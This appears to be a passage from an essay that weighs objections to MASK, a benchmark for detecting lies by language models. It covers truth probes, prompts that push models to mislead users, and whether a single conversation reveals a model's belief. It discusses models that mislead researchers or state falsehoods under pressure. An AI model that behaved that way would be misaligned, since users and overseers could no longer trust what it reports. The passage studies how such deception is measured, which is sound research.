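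Someone who looks for tokens would object that the answer MASK treats as the model's belief is just another output. A model might mislead the researchers in both answers, and they would then find no contradiction. She would rather use a probe to check whether the model still internally marks the fact as true while denying it. A reliable probe would give better evidence of a lie, but so far truth probes have given similar readings for claims that models held to firmly and claims they soon gave up.

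She could make a stronger objection to one part of MASK. In some examples, the researchers put the relevant facts in the model's instructions and encourage it to tell the user something else. They don't ask the model what it believes in these cases, because they assume it believes the facts it was given. But a model may go along with its instructions without believing what they say, as Slocum and colleagues' prompted models seemed to. The assumption is probably harmless, though, when the model has no reason to doubt those facts.

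A critic who cares about behaviour would object that one answer is too little evidence of a belief, because a belief should also show up in decisions and bets. Smolin and Wilder's results partly address this objection. For the best models, a single numerical probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. It predicted much less well for weaker models, so what looks like a lie may only be inconsistency. The models they tested also had no reason to mislead anyone, whereas MASK is designed to test models that do.

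If each conversation is a separate believer, and the researchers ask for the model's belief in one conversation and apply the pressure in another, the believer that makes the false statement is not the one that told them what it believed. MASK can still use the first conversation as evidence about the second, since conversations that run on the same weights tend to agree, particularly about well-known facts. The evidence is weaker when the model has to form an opinion for itself, or when the pressure brings out a different persona. If the second conversation had formed a different opinion before it answered, its statement would contradict what the first one believed without being a lie.
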